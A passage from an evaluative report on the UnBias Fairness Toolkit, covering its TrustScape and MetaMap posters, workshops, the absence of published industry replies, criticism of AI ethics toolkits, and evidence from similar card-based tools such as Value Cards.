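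The health-app workshops had a similar problem. The facilitators did not record the conversations, and some sticky notes had only a few words. A note reading "data sharing" could be a complaint about advertisers or a request for hospitals to share records, and a month later nobody can tell which. Ito-Jaeger and colleagues recommend asking people to write a sentence. This matters even more for stickers, which are quick to use and just as ambiguous. A facilitator could ask participants to write "because" and a reason beside each sticker.

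The lists of keywords and sketches are also long, so the advice is to send them out early. Sending them early might increase the risk of steering people towards concerns from the list. A teacher could reduce this risk by asking pupils to write down their own experience before they look at the stickers.

Worksheets can collect detailed responses. In the website study, the researchers analysed the worksheets and transcripts separately and found the same themes and subthemes in both. This may be because participants had a week to look at the materials, filled in the worksheet after the discussion, and each had a whole worksheet to themselves. It may also have helped that they were discussing a single website, which they had just looked at page by page.

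This is a promising result for a school or youth group, which is unlikely to record and transcribe a discussion. It would be more convincing if different people had analysed the two sets of data without seeing each other's results. The paper describes one author doing the coding, with meetings to discuss it. Someone who has found a theme in the transcripts will tend to notice it in the worksheets. Themes such as "privacy and data protection" are also broad, so two sources can share them and still differ in the details a company would need to fix something.

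### Replying with a MetaMap

Someone who wants to reply to a TrustScape places a copy of it on a MetaMap and adds a response. In reply to the poster about weight-loss videos, someone from the app might explain why one video changed the recommendations, what the "not interested" button does and whether the company would consider a way to start afresh. A regulator might explain which rules apply and how to complain.

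In an early description, the University of Oxford called the tool an "Empathy MetaMap" and said that people from platforms, government and research would work together on a response from their whole sector. A joint reply might be easier for employees who don't want to speak for their company, but it would probably be less specific.

UnBias could have asked people at its final showcase for replies. About seventy people from research, policy, law, industry and education attended the event in London on 1 October 2018, where the team presented the toolkit (UnBias, 2018). Six TrustScapes were already online by then.

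The project's website has no published reply. It lists 14 posts under TrustScapes and one under MetaMaps, and the numbers were the same in August 2025. The MetaMaps post is the launch announcement of 6 September 2018, which Koene also filed under four other headings. None of the 14 TrustScapes has a comment. Five years after the launch, the TrustScapes paper still described the publication of MetaMaps as a future event and gave no example of one.

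Someone may have replied with a MetaMap on social media or in private. But a teacher can't show pupils a completed one from the site, and shouldn't promise them that a company will answer.

The timing probably made replies harder to get, because the last eight posters appeared two months before the project's funding ended and someone had to keep finding people to reply. Companies also had little reason to answer an anonymous poster that was not addressed to them, and a public reply might need approval from their lawyers.

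Participants in two of the later studies did get a response, though not through a MetaMap, because the people who asked for their concerns also controlled what they were complaining about. The website's team, for example, could change the cookie buttons. A school could do the same by choosing something it uses itself, such as its software for setting homework or monitoring pupils' browsing, and asking the member of staff responsible to fill in a MetaMap. Ideally, that person would agree to this before the session.

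A reply also has to cover the suggestions that nobody intends to adopt. In ExTRAPPOLATE, the researchers wrote a response to every comment but had time to present only some of them in the last workshop. Patients and carers asked for an extra meeting, where they complained that the team had not explained why it left out certain suggestions and that their role was smaller than they had expected. Andrews and colleagues concluded that they should have set out the role in writing at the start and let participants rank the suggestions by importance. For a MetaMap, the group could mark the one request it most wants answered, and whoever replies could be asked to give a reason if the answer is no.

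## Judging whether the toolkit works

The toolkit includes two Value Perception Worksheets for assessment, one for participants and one for industry. Each has a matrix for exploring motivations, opportunities, costs and values, along with other factors that cut across or link them.

The 14-year-old who made a poster about weight-loss videos might list being upset by the recommendations as her motivation, and the chance to tell the company as her opportunity. Her costs would include an afternoon of her time and having to discuss something private in front of classmates. She might write under values that three other people in the group had the same problem. Someone who replied from the video app might list curiosity about young users as a motivation, and the hours spent getting a public reply approved as the main cost.

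Answers like these would help a facilitator. If half the group listed embarrassment as a cost, for example, the next group could make posters individually. But the worksheets don't test learning, and people can find an afternoon worthwhile without understanding algorithms any better. The industry sheet also can't show why companies failed to reply to the TrustScapes, because only participants would fill it in.

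UnBias doesn't appear to have published any results from the worksheets. When the Nottingham team evaluated the Awareness Cards, it used questionnaires with seven-point ratings instead. A facilitator could still make good use of the sheets, perhaps by asking participants to fill in their motivations and expected costs beforehand and the rest afterwards.

### Demonstrations, workshops and listings

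Webb and Koene (2018) announced demonstrations of the toolkit at the Victoria and Albert Museum's Digital Design Weekend, about two weeks after its release. The artist Manu Luksch wrote on her website that she had enjoyed the presentation, so it did take place. Horizon lists four more events:

| Event | Who ran the session | What it involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change Forum, with the consultancy Fluxx and the newspaper publisher News UK | Perez Vallejos, Dowthwaite and colleagues from Oxford | People from the media industry used the Awareness Cards and reflected on the intentions and values behind algorithms |
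| Festival of Science and Curiosity, Nottingham | Creswick and Dowthwaite | Card games and activities with the public |
| EuroDIG 2019, a European conference on internet governance | Koene | A session on "algorithmic literacy", with games from the Facilitator Booklet |
| MyData conference, Helsinki | Koene | Another session on the same subject, planned for September 2019 |

Horizon announced the MyData session in advance, so its page shows only that the session was planned. The events show that the cards could be used with different audiences, but members of the project ran all of them, and Horizon reports no feedback or follow-up. A follow-up would have been most interesting for the media workshop, because people who work for a newspaper may have some say in how its website recommends articles. Someone could have asked them six months later whether they had changed anything.

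Several organisations also list the toolkit. Science Gallery London offers it as a download, the Big Data Literacy website describes it as a printable teaching resource, and the Participation Pool, a collection of materials for public participation, has an entry for it. These listings show that people thought the toolkit worth sharing, but not that anyone printed it. The gallery and the Participation Pool largely repeat UnBias's description, so their entries aren't independent reviews.

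The toolkit has come closest to sustained use in the series of health studies that adapted the TrustScape, but every research team included at least one author of the TrustScapes paper.

There seems to be no published account of a teacher using the toolkit without the project's involvement. UnBias lists more than 24 public engagement events and mentions outreach sessions with schools, but doesn't specify which of them used the toolkit. The lack of published accounts is only weak evidence that teachers don't use it, because few teachers write up their lessons and someone who downloads a free set of cards has little reason to tell the designers. But many teachers may never have heard of it. In 2019 the Nottingham team had a few printed Facilitator Booklets and was still working out how to distribute the booklet more widely.

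### Praise for the toolkit

The most enthusiastic praise on Horizon's website is for a different toolkit, Lane's later AI for Decision Makers. Horizon's page of the same name quotes Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2017 and 2018, calling it "the best bit of communication in this area I have ever seen". He mentions the Fairness Toolkit only to call the later one its "perfect complement" and to add that any organisation could adopt the two together. Cyber Security Oxford's *UnBias AI for Decision Makers Toolkit* reprints the quotation in a notice recommending the later toolkit as a Christmas present.

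Clement-Jones did not help make either toolkit, but UnBias had contributed to his committee's inquiry, and Horizon printed his praise above a notice that Proboscis was raising money to manufacture at least 500 copies. Having chaired an inquiry into AI, he is well placed to judge whether the cards explain the subject clearly. But he doesn't mention seeing a group use them, so his comments are better evidence that the cards are clearly written than that they lead to good discussions.

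The Facilitator Booklet includes comments from people who used the Awareness Cards. One participant thought them useful for anyone without much knowledge, particularly in diverse groups, where the discussion would get "beyond basic conversation". Another considered "The Motivation Game" a good social activity for older people. Neither comment is independent, because UnBias chose which comments to print and the participants had helped to devise the games. The remark about diverse groups is still worth following up, because participants in the chatbot study also valued hearing from people unlike themselves.

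### AI for Decision Makers

Koene commissioned AI for Decision Makers at EY, the accounting and consulting firm. Lane designed it, and Angus drew the illustrations, as she had for the Fairness Toolkit. It consists of a card deck and a handbook. People from different parts of an organisation use them to compare an existing or planned AI system with the organisation's mission, vision, values and ethics. According to Science Gallery London's *Unbias AI For Decision Makers*, this should reveal where the system conflicts with them and where different people's responsibilities overlap. For example, a hospital might be considering software that decides which patients to see first. A doctor, a lawyer, a manager and someone from IT could use the cards and find that each had assumed another would check it for bias. Unlike a class of teenagers with a TrustScape, these people can change the system or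 refuse to buy it. But the patients may not be in the room, so someone would have to bring in their concerns, perhaps with a TrustScape from the Fairness Toolkit.

### Criticism of ethics toolkits

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), Wong, Madaio and Merrill examined 27 AI ethics toolkits, most of them for developers, data scientists or designers. They excluded classroom kits and did not examine the UnBias toolkit, so only some of their criticism applies to a toolkit for the public.

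Their main complaint is that many toolkits describe fairness as a social problem but mostly provide technical tasks for individual technical staff. The Fairness Toolkit doesn't have this fault, since groups can use it without knowing anything about code.

Wong and colleagues also found that toolkits often urge developers to consult the people a system affects, but give little guidance on how to find or work with them. The UnBias booklet gives plenty of practical advice on working with members of the public, but finding someone in industry to answer them is difficult.

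Their criticism of how toolkits are supposed to bring about change is more damaging. Many toolkits rely on people reflecting on a problem or discussing it with colleagues, but don't explain how this would change a product when those people have little power over it. A teenager has even less power over an app than a junior engineer at the company that makes it. On the TrustScape, she can say what she would like to see done, but she isn't asked who could do it or how to persuade them.

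The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which the civil liberties group ACLU of Washington helped to produce, is one of the few exceptions in the study. It gives community groups questions about a specific system to put to policymakers and technology vendors. A facilitator could borrow this idea by adding a fifth prompt to the TrustScape: "Who could change this, and how can we reach them?" For software that a school has bought, the answer might be the head teacher, who is much easier to reach than a social media company.

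Wong and colleagues also worry that the idea of a toolkit suggests that the right tool can solve an ethical problem. UnBias mostly avoids this because its cards lead to arguments instead of a fairness score. But someone playing "Playing the Algorithm!" who gives up a Data card because it conflicts with a right might assume that this has removed the unfairness. In the earlier hiring example, deleting every applicant's gender might not help much, since the algorithm could still favour people whose hobbies and previous jobs resemble those of a mostly male staff. This would be worth pointing out before the final debate.

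A toolkit that people can use anywhere may not address the circumstances in which a particular system operates. The TrustScape largely avoids this problem because it starts from someone's own experience. The Example cards are more prone to it. They date from 2018, so a facilitator whose group wants to talk about AI chatbots will have to supply a newer case.

A review from Manchester Metropolitan University focuses more on whether people can use toolkits than on the assumptions behind them. For *Building Trustworthy AI Solutions*, Crockett, Colyer and colleagues (2021) asked independent experts to assess 77 toolkits against 33 criteria, with small and medium-sized businesses in mind. They found few examples of practical application, little guidance on using the toolkits and very low uptake by these businesses. These findings describe toolkits as a group and need not all apply to UnBias, which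 offers unusually detailed guidance for its cards. But the MetaMap does lack practical examples, since facilitators have no completed one to copy.

### Evidence for similar tools

In *Value Cards* (2020), Shen, Wu and colleagues tested a deck of cards in a computer science course at Carnegie Mellon University. The main cards describe eight versions of an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Each version makes different trade-offs. For example, one might wrongly flag fewer people who would not reoffend but miss more of those who would. Some teams also received cards that gave each student a role, such as judge or defendant, and some received a checklist of questions about the people affected. Each team of about four had to discuss which version to recommend to policymakers, and 10 of the 14 teams reached agreement.

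Sixty-two students took part. The researchers could compare quiz results for 53 of them, whose average score rose from 68% before the activity to 84% a week after it. The quizzes asked students to calculate measures such as the false positive rate and to weigh one measure against another. The researchers also asked which measures mattered most in designing an algorithm, and students chose an average of 2.8 after the activity, up from 2.3. Many had at first favoured whichever version was most accurate overall, so this may mean they had begun to care about who is harmed by the mistakes.

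This is better evidence than UnBias has for its cards, because the students had to answer questions about the subject instead of rating their own knowledge, and they still did better a week later. It doesn't establish that the cards caused the improvement. Every team used the main cards, so no group learned the same material in another way. The course had only just introduced these ideas, and other teaching during the week may have helped. The second quiz was about loans instead of reoffending, and students might have found it easier. Even if the cards worked for these students, 13-year-olds with no technical training might get much less from them.

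A quiz also wouldn't measure whether public discussion has improved, which is part of UnBias's aim. The AI Literacy Toolkit, a set of cards Freya Smith created in 2023 to help people without a technical background work with AI developers, offers a closer model for measuring this. Imperial College London reports that using the cards led to a statistically significant increase in participants' critical feedback and in the breadth of their questions about AI. Because people ask questions during a discussion, the breadth of those questions is more relevant to the Awareness Cards than participants' ratings of their own knowledge.

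Small samples are common in this field. *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020), for instance, describes five workshops in which 20 people from research and business used cards to consider the ethics of new technology.

 

*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) relies on the opinions of 30 survey participants, who gave its value cards an average of 6.57 for clarity. Some said the cards made them "slow down". Such ratings have the same weakness as the UnBias questionnaires, but the paper gives the number of participants and the spread of their answers, so readers can judge how far to trust the average.

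A youth organisation could adapt the Imperial approach to test the Awareness Cards. Half the groups would spend a session with the cards, and the other half with a newspaper article about algorithms. In the next session, every group would discuss the same unfamiliar case, such as a school that uses software to predict which pupils will fail their exams. Someone who didn't know which groups had used the cards would count the different questions each group asked about the data, the pupils' rights and the people who might lose out. The test would need several groups of each kind, because one talkative teenager could distort a single group's count.
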